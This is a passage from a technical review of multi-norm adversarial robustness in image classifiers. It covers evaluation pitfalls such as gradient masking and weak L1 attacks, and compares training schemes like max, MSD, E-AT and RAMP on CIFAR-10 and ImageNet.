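The gap for MSD was 12 points on SVHN, but this network was probably far from the best possible. Madaan's full method reached almost the same union accuracy, 34.2%, and its accuracy under L1 attack was 71.3%, compared with 43.4% for MSD. Under L2 attack, its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 62.9% for the network trained only against L2 attacks.

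On Tiny-ImageNet, the max and MSD networks matched the weakest specialist almost exactly. The L-infinity specialist already had a union accuracy of 29.4%, so L1 and L2 attacks fooled almost no images that L-infinity attacks hadn't fooled. At those budgets, union accuracy could hardly reveal a conflict between the types. However, the max network was 5 points less accurate against L1 attacks and 2.5 points less accurate against L2 attacks than the specialists for those norms.

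## Measurement errors that hide or exaggerate the trade-off

The gap to the specialists is the difference between two measured accuracies, so it is wrong whenever the attacks miss more adversarial examples for one model than for the other. The largest such errors were on MNIST, but L1 attacks were also a common source of error on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, L1 changes of up to 10 and L2 changes of up to 2, separately and then together. They tested each network with gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of the loss, and with gradient-free attacks, which use only the network's predictions. The Pointwise Attack, a gradient-free attack by Schott and colleagues, starts from a noisy image that the network misclassifies and restores pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified.

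| Training | L1, gradient-based (SLIDE) | L1, gradient-free (Pointwise) | L1, all attacks | L2, gradient-based | L2, gradient-free | L2, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L1 only | 78.6% | 91.6% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| L2 only | 70.4% | 89.7% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three, max | 72.1% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

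Gradient-based attacks did more damage than gradient-free ones against the L1 and L2 specialists, as expected given that they have more information, but they did less damage against the L-infinity specialist. All the L1 attacks together reduced the L-infinity specialist's accuracy to 12.1%, about the same as the 12.4% of an undefended network. Testing it with SLIDE alone would have put its accuracy at 66.9%.

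Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters have very small weights. The few with a large weight look at a single pixel value *x* and compute

$$z=\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-0.3)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad z=\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-0.7)\big).$$

In a similar network by Mądry and colleagues, one of these filters has a threshold of 0.3 and α = 1.34. Most MNIST pixels are black background (0) or white ink (1). An L-infinity attacker can raise a background pixel only to 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero, and can lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.94 to 0.54. No filter switches on or off, so the loss changes smoothly and the gradient is a good guide for the attack.

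An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a background pixel to 1, which lifts the filter's output from 0 to 0.94. But the output stays flat until the pixel passes 0.3, so its gradient is zero at the start and doesn't reveal this effect. The attacker has to choose a few pixels from hundreds without knowing which ones matter. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two digits, it rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attacks had succeeded in directions that the gradient-based attacks never explored.

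Tramèr and Boneh object to an earlier explanation that L-infinity training merely makes gradients very small. They argue that this would not explain why gradient-based attacks still work well in the L-infinity norm.

The same flatness can distort training. Under the gradient-based L2 attack, the L-infinity specialist scores 78.1%, while the L2 specialist, which trained on that attack, scores 74.7%. The L2 specialist could therefore have reduced its training loss further by learning thresholds. The solution it learned instead happened to resist stronger attacks much better. Joint training encourages thresholds because they stop L-infinity attacks, and the thresholds then make the L1 and L2 training losses misleadingly low as well.

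### How much of the MNIST failure is masking

The joint network in the last row of the table has a union accuracy of 52.4%, which is 19.4 points below the weakest specialist's 71.8%. This gap is nearly four times the one Tramèr and Boneh measured for L-infinity and L1 on CIFAR-10. Their results for individual attacks show roughly how much of the drop in accuracy would have been missed by gradient-based tests.

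| Perturbation type | Specialist | Joint network | Loss | Part that only gradient-free attacks revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 71.7% | 19.4 points | None |
| L1 | 78.5% | 62.6% | 15.9 points | At most 7.4 points |
| L2 | 71.8% | 56.0% | 15.8 points | At most 15.8 points |

The limits in the last column come from the strongest single gradient-based attack for each norm. Under these attacks, the joint network kept 70.0% accuracy for L1 and 71.8% for L2. Masking could therefore account for all of the L2 loss and up to half of the L1 loss. The attacks used in training missed many damaging L1 and L2 changes, so the network never learned to resist them.

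Masking in the tests can't explain the L-infinity loss, because the gradient-based attack found all of those failures. The loss may reflect a real conflict, because the thresholds that block L-infinity changes give a large weight to any single pixel that crosses them, and an L1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten background pixels white. But a network trained on more effective L1 and L2 attacks might have reached a better compromise, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable on these digits. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending training methods with provable guarantees to several perturbation types.

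### Why L1 attacks were slow

The standard L1 attack is weak even without masking, because it changes only one number per step. With *g* for the gradient, the L1 step of length 1 that raises the loss fastest is

$$\arg\max_{\|v\|_1\le1} g^\top v=\operatorname{sign}(g_j)\,e_j,\qquad j=\arg\max_i|g_i|,$$

where *e*ⱼ changes only the *j*-th number. An L-infinity attack moves all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at every step, while 20 steps of this L1 attack change at most 20 of them.

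SLIDE, short for Sparse L1 Descent, is the faster attack that Tramèr and Boneh built for their L1 training. At each step it selects the largest entries of the gradient, by default the top 1%, or about 31 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. It skips any number already at 0 or 1 that would have to move outside that range. It then moves the selected numbers by equal amounts, each in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the total change back into the L1 ball if it exceeds the budget. On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-number attack did and was competitive with EAD, a slower optimisation-based attack.

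### The attack that respects the pixel range

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that SLIDE still left part of its L1 budget unused. An altered image's total change must stay within the L1 budget, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. SLIDE and the L1 attack by Maini and colleagues enforced these conditions one after the other, first projecting into the L1 ball and then clipping values outside the range.

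Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.2, the L1 budget is 0.6, and an attack step would raise them by 0.8 and 0.6. Projection onto the L1 ball reduces both changes by 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.2. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.2, and half the budget goes unused. The exact projection onto the L1 ball and the valid pixel range together gives 0.1 and 0.5, which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and uses strictly less under fairly weak conditions. They also showed that the exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute.

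The range also changes the best step. No pixel value can move by more than 1, so an attacker with a budget of 12 can't use it all on one value. The best step pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 covers slightly more than 24 values. This partly justifies changing many values at once, as SLIDE does, but SLIDE changes a fixed number of them, and the best number depends on the image and the gradient.

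Croce and Hein's own attack adjusts how many input values it changes at each step. It starts with a fifth of them, then changes fewer based on how many its best attempt so far has altered. A stronger version searches first with three times the allowed budget, then with twice, and finishes within the allowed budget. On the two CIFAR-10 networks they compared the attacks on, 25 steps of the basic version were more effective than 100 steps of the older attacks.

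They combined the stronger version with two other attacks, one of them gradient-free, to form an L1 version of AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each network.

### Which claims fell

Croce and Hein retested published CIFAR-10 networks with this set on 1,000 images, at an L1 budget of 12.

| Network | Trained to resist | Reported L1 accuracy | Retested | Drop |
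|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, avg | L-infinity, L2 and L1 | 54.0% | 46.8% | 7.2 points |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | L-infinity, L2 and L1 | 53.0% | 46.5% | 6.5 points |
| Madaan and colleagues | L-infinity, L2 and L1 | 55.0% | 51.9% | 3.1 points |
| Kim and colleagues (2020) | L-infinity | 81.2% | 15.1% | 66.1 points |
| Xu and Yang (2020) | L-infinity | 59.6% | 7.6% | 52.0 points |

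The last two rows matter most for the trade-off. If the reported figures had been right, networks built for L-infinity robustness would have matched or beaten the joint networks against L1 attacks, and there would have been little trade-off to explain. The figure for Kim and colleagues comes from a network that Croce and Hein retrained with the original code because the original network wasn't available. Both networks also did poorly at a smaller L1 budget of 8, scoring 30.1% and 21.0%.

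The retest uncovered a different kind of error in Madaan and colleagues' paper, which gives the L1 budget as 2000/255, or about 7.8. They told Croce and Hein that the reported 55.0% was for a budget of 12. If the same is true of their other CIFAR-10 results, those networks were also given a harder L1 test than the paper describes.

A drop in L1 accuracy lowers union accuracy only if the newly misclassified images had been classified correctly under all the other attacks. The MSD network's reported union accuracy was 47.0%, but the retest gives a range of 40.5% to 46.5% on comparable images.

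In 2026, Scionis and colleagues retested one of Maini's networks, which they described only as trained on all three norms. Its accuracy was 40.3% under L1 attack and 35.5% under L-infinity attack, so its union accuracy is at most 35.5%. Maini and colleagues had reported L-infinity accuracies of at least 42.5% for all three of their joint networks. They used a slightly smaller L-infinity budget (0.03 instead of 8/255), but that probably explains only one or two percentage points of the difference.

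### Errors in both directions

Weak attacks make the gap look too small when they miss failures of the joint network and so inflate its union accuracy, and too large when they overestimate the accuracy of the specialists it is compared with. Both errors have affected estimates of how much L1 accuracy is lost through joint training.

Maini's L1 specialist at first seemed 16 points more robust to L1 attacks than the MSD network, but it fell 45 points behind when the team added gradient-free attacks. Croce and Hein then trained an L1 specialist of the same depth on their own attack. In the retest, its accuracy under L1 attack was 60.3%, compared with 46.5% for the MSD network, so the estimated loss in L1 robustness from using MSD was about 14 points.

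The first specialist failed because of the attack it trained on. Croce and Hein also saw L1 training collapse this way, producing networks that resisted little besides the training attack. They suspect that the usual L1 attack always alters a similar number of pixel values, so the network never trains on the rest of the perturbation set. Training with their adaptive attack, which varies this number, didn't collapse, though they say they have no final explanation.

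The same retests give a rough check on the 5.1-point gap that Tramèr and Boneh found on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of about 7.8. Tramèr and Boneh relied mainly on the SLIDE and EAD attacks. At a budget of 8, the better of these two overestimated the robust accuracy of Croce and Hein's L1 specialist by 1.0 point and that of three joint networks by 2.0 to 2.6 points. If Tramèr and Boneh's networks behaved similarly, stronger L1 attacks would widen their gap by about a point, so weak attacks probably hid a little of the gap and are unlikely to have created it.

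Tramèr and Boneh also looked for gradient masking on CIFAR-10 and found no sign of it. Their better joint network was 83.4% accurate under the Pointwise Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 63.1% under SLIDE, which does. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Pointwise Attack does poorly on photographs. In Croce and Hein's tests, the MSD network was 72.7% accurate under the Pointwise Attack but 63.5% under their own gradient-free attack, which tries random square-shaped changes.

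### Two meanings of "union"

A result can also mislead when the attacks are strong but the score is mislabeled. For example, *Generalist++* by Wang and colleagues reports a "union" score that is a mean. The mean and the true union can rank networks in opposite orders, as with these two imaginary networks tested on ten images.

| Network | L-infinity attack fools | L2 attack fools | Mean accuracy | Union accuracy |
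|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | images 1 to 6 | images 1 and 2 | 60% | 40% |
| B | images 1 to 5 | images 1 to 5 | 50% | 50% |

Network A has the better mean because it is very robust to L2 attacks, but an attacker who can choose the norm gains nothing by using L2 against A. Such an attacker fools A on six images and B on five.

Wang and colleagues report 55.67% "union" accuracy for their 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, but this is the average of its accuracies under L-infinity attack (46.24%) and L2 attack (65.09%). For a network trained with Jiang and Singh's method, they report 51.95%, the average of 48.32% and 55.57%. Their own network leads by 3.7 points on this score. True union accuracy counts only images that withstand both attacks, so it can't exceed 46.24% for their network or 48.32% for the other. If nearly every image that withstands the L-infinity attack also withstands the L2 attack,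 the ranking reverses.

Average and union accuracy can be much further apart when L1 attacks are included. Croce and Hein report the two separately in their later work on fine-tuning, where one L-infinity specialist has an average accuracy of 38.5% and a union accuracy of 7.7%.

### What a reliable evaluation includes in 2026

Robustness to each perturbation type has to be tested with several different attacks, and the L1 attacks have to keep pixel values within the valid range. For networks with ordinary adversarial training, Croce and Hein consider two versions of their adaptive gradient attack accurate enough, which makes it practical to test large networks in three norms. Other defences also have to be tested with a strong gradient-free attack. One CIFAR-10 network in *Mind the Box* had 75.0% accuracy under a gradient-based L1 attack with 1,000 steps, but only 16.9% under the full set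 of attacks.

The attacks also need enough computing time. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, L1 estimates improved the most when the attacks could query the network more often. The researchers acknowledge that their attack sets contain no gradient-free attacks, so these sets could still miss gradient masking.

To measure a trade-off, researchers have to run the same attacks, with the same budgets and number of restarts, on the joint network and on every specialist. They should also test the specialists on attacks not used in training, since a collapsed specialist makes the benchmark meaningless. They have to compute union accuracy from a record of which attacks succeeded on which images. Publishing those records along with the accuracy for each perturbation type would let others recompute union accuracy when a stronger attack appears.

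## Changing the training recipe with the network held fixed

The images in a dataset limit the union accuracy that any classifier can reach. If one training recipe gives 40% and another gives 44% with the same network, training images and budgets, the limit must be at least 44%, and the first recipe's 4-point shortfall wasn't due to the data or the size of the network. If a new recipe doesn't help, however, the remaining loss may still be avoidable with a recipe that nobody has tried.

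The union accuracy itself has to rise, because the gap to the specialists also shrinks when the specialists get worse. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with each of three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient directly, AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, and Muon evens out each layer's update so that no direction dominates. The study used the usual budgets and trained the joint networks on either an L-infinity or an L1 attack in each batch of images.

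| Optimizer | L-infinity specialist | L2 specialist | L1 specialist | Union accuracy of joint network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.8% | 65.5% | 53.1% | 40.4% | 5.4 points |
| AdamW | 39.6% | 58.8% | 49.6% | 36.5% | 3.1 points |
| Muon | 43.9% | 64.1% | 51.7% | 39.3% | 4.6 points |

AdamW has the smallest gap between the specialist and the joint network, but its joint network is also the least robust. Its L-infinity specialist is 6.2 points below the one trained with SGD, and its joint network is 3.8 points below. The gap is smaller because the specialist lost more robustness than the joint network did, so it is not evidence about a conflict between norms.

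When training stops also matters. The figures in the table come from the point in training when L-infinity accuracy was highest. By the end of the 100 epochs, the SGD joint network's union accuracy had fallen from 40.4% to 35.1%, a loss about as large as the network's gap to the specialists.

### Alternating between L1 and L-infinity

Croce and Hein wanted joint training to take no more compute than training against a single norm. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs one attack per batch, either L1 or L-infinity. It never uses L2 attacks because, by the convex-hull argument, robustness to the two extreme norms should extend to L2 changes.

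When a network trains from scratch, simple alternation between the two attacks works well. For short fine-tuning of an existing specialist, E-AT more often picks the attack that the network currently handles worse. The probability of picking norm *p* is

$$P(p)=\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1+\text{err}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where err*ₚ* is a running average of the network's error under that attack on its training batches. Suppose the network fails on 92% of images under L1 attack and 52% under L-infinity attack. E-AT then uses the L1 attack for 64% of the batches, and this share falls as the network learns to resist L1 changes.

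Croce and Hein fine-tuned an 18-layer L-infinity specialist for three epochs, separately with E-AT and with each of the older schemes. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity specialist | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 s |
| + random sampling | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 s |
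| + avg | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 s |
| + max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 s |
| + MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 s |
| + E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 s |

In about eight minutes of training, E-AT raised L1 accuracy by 41 points and union accuracy by 34.5 points, while L-infinity accuracy fell by 3.8 points. L2 accuracy rose by 8.3 points even though the fine-tuning included no L2 attacks. The specialist's extreme weakness against L1 attacks therefore came mostly from its training, since the same network could learn to resist them while losing little L-infinity accuracy.

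### Why the schemes give similar results

Union accuracy varies by 0.2 to 0.8 points between repeated runs of the same scheme, so max, MSD and E-AT are effectively tied. Random sampling and avg are at most 2 points behind.

The five schemes may have produced similar results because the images or the 18-layer network set a common limit, or because all five started from the same specialist and had only three epochs to diverge. Croce and Hein's results for training from scratch suggest that the second explanation matters. Union accuracy there ranged from 40.1% for avg to 44.0% for max, about twice the spread seen with fine-tuning, and the best network did better than any of the fine-tuned ones.

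The starting point also affects how well the network resists each norm. When Croce and Hein applied E-AT to an L1 specialist of the same depth, they obtained 40.3% accuracy under L-infinity attack and 55.7% under L1 attack. Starting from the L-infinity specialist had given 44.3% and 48.7%.

Their experiments with the L1 specialist also show how much robustness a network can lose by forgetting. Three epochs of training on L-infinity attacks alone raised its L-infinity accuracy from 22.0% to 44.2%, but lowered its L1 accuracy from 60.3% to 25.4%. With E-AT, which kept L1 attacks in the training, L1 accuracy fell only to 55.7%. Including both attacks thus left L1 accuracy 30 points higher and L-infinity accuracy about 4 points lower than training on L-infinity attacks alone. Training on one norm after another greatly exaggerates the conflict between them.

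### Pairing predictions across norms

Jiang and Singh designed *RAMP* to reduce this kind of forgetting. For each image, it runs attacks in two norms, *q* and *r*, and trains the network on the loss

$$L_{\text{RAMP}}=L_{\max}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct under}\ q}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_q^{(i)}\,\|\,p_r^{(i)}\big).$$

The first term is the loss of the max scheme, applied to the two norms. In the second term, *p*_q and *p*_r are the class probabilities the network gives the two attacked versions of an image. The KL divergence measures how much they differ, and is zero when they agree. The sum covers only the *n*_c images that the network classifies correctly under attack *q*, and λ weights the second term. Jiang and Singh call the method logit pairing, after the raw scores (logits) from which a network computes its probabilities.

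Suppose a network gives the correct label, "horse", a probability of 70% for the L-infinity version of a photograph and 30% for the L1 version. The max scheme trains only on the L1 version, which has the higher loss, so it does nothing to keep the network correct on the L-infinity version. The additional term pulls the L1 prediction towards the L-infinity prediction, which makes the network less likely to lose the robustness it already has.

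Jiang and Singh choose L-infinity and L1 because, they say, these norms have the largest balls by volume at the usual budgets. But in 3,072 dimensions the L2 ball is larger than the L1 ball. Cubes with the same volumes as the three balls would have sides of 0.063 for L-infinity, 0.037 for L2 and 0.021 for L1. The choice is still sensible, since models trained against only one of these two norms do especially badly against attacks in the other.

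When it trains a network from scratch, *RAMP* also uses ordinary training. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on attacked images. For each layer, it then multiplies the ordinary weight update by the cosine of the angle between the two copies' updates, or discards the ordinary update if the cosine is negative, and averages the result with the adversarial update. If the updates are 60 degrees apart, for example, it halves the ordinary update before averaging. The extra training takes about 6 seconds per epoch, compared with 78 for standard adversarial training.

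### How much *RAMP* improves on the max scheme

Jiang and Singh tested 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks at three sets of budgets. The table gives their union accuracies, except for the E-AT and max results at the usual budgets, which come from Croce and Hein.

| Budgets | Training | E-AT | Max | *RAMP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | From scratch | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| Usual | Fine-tuning | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
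| L-infinity reduced to 2/255 | From scratch | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| L-infinity reduced to 2/255 | Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| L2 raised to 1.5 | From scratch | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| L2 raised to 1.5 | Fine-tuning | 31.5% | 36.6% | 36.9% |

*RAMP* has the highest union accuracy in every row, but its lead over max at the usual budgets is about as large as the variation between runs. The lead also depends on λ. The 44.6% union accuracy comes from λ = 5. With λ = 2, the value Jiang and Singh selected for training from scratch, it is 44.0%, the same as for max. The improvement on unaltered images is clearer, with 82.1% accuracy at λ = 2 against 80.4% for max.

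With the smaller L-infinity budget, *RAMP* outperforms max by 2.7 points when both train from scratch, but by only 0.1 when both fine-tune an L-infinity specialist. The fine-tuned max network also outperforms the *RAMP* network trained from scratch. Starting from a specialist therefore seems to provide much of the same benefit as using *RAMP*.

At this smaller budget, the gap to the specialists is close to zero. The L1 and L2 budgets are unchanged, so the L1 specialist is the weakest. Croce and Hein's 18-layer L1 specialists have accuracies of 59.5% and 60.3%, and the fine-tuned *RAMP* network has a union accuracy of 60.1%. These figures come from different papers with slightly different attacks, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But they show no sign that resisting all three attacks is harder than resisting L1 attacks alone.

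### The trade-off as a shift between distributions

Jiang and Singh attribute the trade-off to the different distributions of images that the attacks create. Applying L-infinity changes to every photograph in a dataset produces a new collection of images, and applying L1 changes produces another that differs from both the originals and the L-infinity versions. A network that adapts to one collection tends to do worse on the others.

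In *RAMP*, a network trained only against L-infinity attacks lost much of its L-infinity robustness on the training images after one epoch of training on L1 attacks. After one epoch of the paper's own method instead, the network had 28% more union robustness than after L1 training alone and 14% more than after E-AT.

This explanation fits the forgetting that occurs when training moves from one attack to another, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on both collections does worse than the specialists. A difference between two collections forces errors only when the same picture can appear in both with different labels. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks classified every training image correctly under both training attacks, so the two collections didn't conflict there.

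### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

*S2O* adds a penalty to adversarial training that discourages correlations between a network's weights. The penalty is motivated by a mathematical bound on how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. This bound depends partly on the correlations. Calculating them for all the weights would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates them from the outputs of the last layer's units.

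Combined with *RAMP*, the penalty raised union accuracy by 0.8 points at the smaller L-infinity budget and by 0.4 points at the larger L2 budget. *S2O* doesn't report how much these results vary between runs. At the usual budgets, for which *S2O* gives no joint result, the union accuracy of *RAMP* varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs. The penalty also raised the accuracy of an 18-layer L-infinity specialist from 47.1% to 48.3%, so a better joint network doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between joint and specialist networks.

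*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, addresses the problem of choosing among many attacks. A multi-armed bandit is a gambler's problem in which each slot machine pays out at an unknown rate, and the player has to divide their time between the best machine so far and machines that they have barely tried. Here each attack is a machine. The method runs one attack per batch and scores it on three things:

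- how quickly the network's loss under that attack has been falling
- how its losses under other attacks have changed while training used this one
- how rarely training has used the attack so far

Attacks with higher scores are more likely to be selected. Wang and his co-authors used this method to fine-tune an 18-layer L-infinity specialist on three L*p* attacks and 18 others, such as simulated fog and blur. Average accuracy against the 18 other attacks was 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for random sampling. Against the L*p* attacks it was 52.9%, slightly below the 53.8% for random sampling. The main advantage over the avg scheme was speed, since avg took about 20 times as long with 21 attacks. The paper reports only average accuracies, so it's unclear whether the gap in union accuracy shrank.

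*Generalist++*, by Wang and colleagues, trains a separate copy of the network for each norm and continually averages their weights into a shared network. From epoch 75 of 120, it periodically copies the shared weights back to the separate networks, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. Its 18-layer network for L-infinity and L2 reached 46.2% L-infinity accuracy, compared with 44.4% for the L-infinity specialist in the same table.

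This suggests a negative gap, but the specialist is weak. Jiang and Singh's ordinary L-infinity specialist of the same depth reached 47.4%, which would make the gap positive. The paper's E-AT results are also much lower than those of Croce and Hein, who invented the method. Its 18-layer E-AT network had 35.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack and 72.7% on clean images, compared with their 43.0% and 81.9%. How researchers run a method can therefore matter more than which method they choose.

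### The record for one network

The most consistent record is for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch at the usual budgets. Croce and Hein trained the networks for every scheme below except *RAMP*. Their specialists reached accuracies of 48.1% for L-infinity, 68.7% for L2 and 59.5% for L1. The last column shows the gap from the L-infinity specialist's 48.1%.

| Scheme and year | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union | Gap |
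|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg (2019) | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% | 8.0 points |
| Max (2019) | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% | 4.1 points |
| MSD (2019) | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% | 4.2 points |
| Random sampling (2020) | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 7.7 points |
| E-AT (2022) | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 42.4% | 5.7 points |
| *RAMP*, λ = 5 (2024) | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 3.5 points |

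The gap falls from 8.0 points with avg to 3.5 with *RAMP*, so more than half of the loss with avg was avoidable. But most of this improvement was already available in 2019 with the max scheme. Later schemes have reduced the gap by at most another 0.6 points, although E-AT greatly reduced the compute needed for training.

Of the remaining 3.5 points, 2.1 come from the *RAMP* network's lower accuracy under L-infinity attack. The other 1.4 come from images that withstand the L-infinity attack but fail under at least one of the others.

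The average accuracies suggest that the schemes mostly move robustness from one norm to another. They range only from 53.4% to 54.2%, about 5 points below the three specialists' average of 58.8%. The schemes with the highest union accuracy do better against L-infinity attacks, which are the hardest to resist, and worse against L1 attacks. *RAMP*'s L1 accuracy is 11 points below the L1 specialist's, but this barely affects the gap, which is measured against the L-infinity specialist.

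Specialists have also improved since Croce and Hein trained theirs. The ordinary updates that *RAMP* uses raised Jiang and Singh's own L-infinity specialist from 47.4% to 48.3%. *S2O* reports 48.6% for an 18-layer L-infinity specialist trained with TRADES, 51.7% when the training also prepares the network for small harmful changes to its weights, and 52.4% with the *S2O* penalty added. Against the 52.4% specialist, *RAMP*'s gap is 7.8 points instead of 3.5. Part of that increase may disappear if these techniques work equally well in joint training, but *S2O* doesn't test them all together on a joint network.

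## Changing capacity, data and architecture

With the best recipe so far, an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy is still 3.5 points below the accuracy of its weakest specialist. The network may be too small for the joint task, its 50,000 training images may be too few, or its architecture may use the same weights for incompatible tasks. Larger networks and datasets usually raise every robust accuracy, including those of the specialists, so the conflict has eased only if union accuracy rises more than the weakest specialist's accuracy.

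### Two sizes trained from scratch

In 2022 Croce and Hein trained joint networks and specialists in two sizes. The smaller network has 18 layers. The larger, WideResNet-28-10, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width, and an epoch of L-infinity training took about six times as long. The L-infinity specialist was the weakest in both sizes, with 48.1% accuracy for the smaller network and 52.0% for the larger.

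| Scheme | Union, 18 layers | Gap, 18 layers | Union, wide 28 layers | Gap, wide 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 40.1% | 8.0 points | 45.1% | 6.9 points |
| Random sampling | 40.4% | 7.7 points | 45.7% | 6.3 points |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 5.7 points | 46.4% | 5.6 points |
| MSD | 43.9% | 4.2 points | 46.9% | 5.1 points |
| Max | 44.0% | 4.1 points | 47.4% | 4.6 points |

Every scheme gained 3 to 5 points of union accuracy from the larger network, and the specialist gained 3.9. The gap to the specialist shrank by more than a point for the two weakest schemes and grew slightly for the two best, though that growth was within the variation between runs. The extra capacity therefore made the choice of scheme matter less, but the smallest gap stayed at four to five points.

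The larger network also used a different loss and learning-rate schedule, and it trained for 30 epochs instead of 80. Even without these differences, two sizes would be too few to reveal a trend.

### Large networks after brief fine-tuning

Croce and Hein also used E-AT to fine-tune other researchers' published L-infinity specialists for three epochs each. The largest, WideResNet-70-16, has 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. It reached a union accuracy of 51.2%, which they believed to be the highest reported at the time.

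| Network | Extra training images | L-infinity accuracy before | Union accuracy after | Gap to the L-infinity specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | No | 48.1% | 42.2% | 5.9 points |
| 50 layers | No | 50.9% | 43.4% | 7.5 points |
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 56.6% | 46.2% | 10.4 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, first version | Yes | 59.1% | 48.7% | 10.4 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, second version | Yes | 62.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 points |
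| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 65.6% | 51.2% | 14.4 points |

From the first row to the last, the specialists improve by 17.5 points and the joint networks by only 9. The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of network size, because the same team trained both specialists with extra images. The larger specialist is 2.7 points better than the smaller one, but the joint network made from it is 1.1 points better.

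Unequal training time may explain part of the apparent increase in conflict as networks grow. The specialists had a full training run to learn L-infinity robustness, while the joint networks had three epochs to learn L1 robustness without losing L-infinity robustness. A fairer benchmark is a specialist that also had only three epochs to become robust to its norm. Starting from an L2 specialist of the 70-layer design, three epochs of L-infinity training gave 58.5% L-infinity accuracy, about 7 points less than the full training run. Three epochs of E-AT from the same starting point gave a union accuracy of 49.7%. With this benchmark, the gap is 8.8 points instead of 14.4.

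In a similar comparison, the 18-layer network, which started from an L1 specialist, has a gap of 4.1 points. The larger network's gap is still twice as wide, but the different starting points may explain some of the difference.

E-AT also divides its three epochs between two attacks, so it gets less L-infinity training than the benchmark does. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the 18-layer network for 15 epochs instead of three, its union accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.2%. They didn't run the longer version on the 70-layer network, for which one epoch took about 100 minutes without extra images and nearly three hours with them.

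### ImageNet and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Croce and Hein started with three L-infinity specialists, a 50-layer convolutional network and two transformers (DeiT-S and XCiT-S), and fine-tuned each for one epoch on ImageNet. At the L1 budget of 255, L1 attacks were the hardest to resist, so the benchmark for each network is an L1 specialist fine-tuned from the same starting network, also for one epoch.

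| Network | L1 specialist | Union accuracy of joint network | Gap | Gap as a share of the specialist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer convolutional | 27.4% | 21.7% | 5.7 points | 21% |
| DeiT-S | 30.1% | 23.6% | 6.5 points | 22% |
| XCiT-S | 33.9% | 26.7% | 7.2 points | 21% |

The better designs raised the accuracies in both columns, but with each design the joint network's accuracy was about a fifth lower than the specialist's. The three networks are similar in size, so the table compares designs rather than capacity.

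Part of this loss probably comes from E-AT using L1 attacks on only some of the batches in the epoch. But for a 50-layer network that started as an L2 specialist, training for three epochs instead of one raised union accuracy only from 23.1% to 23.7%.

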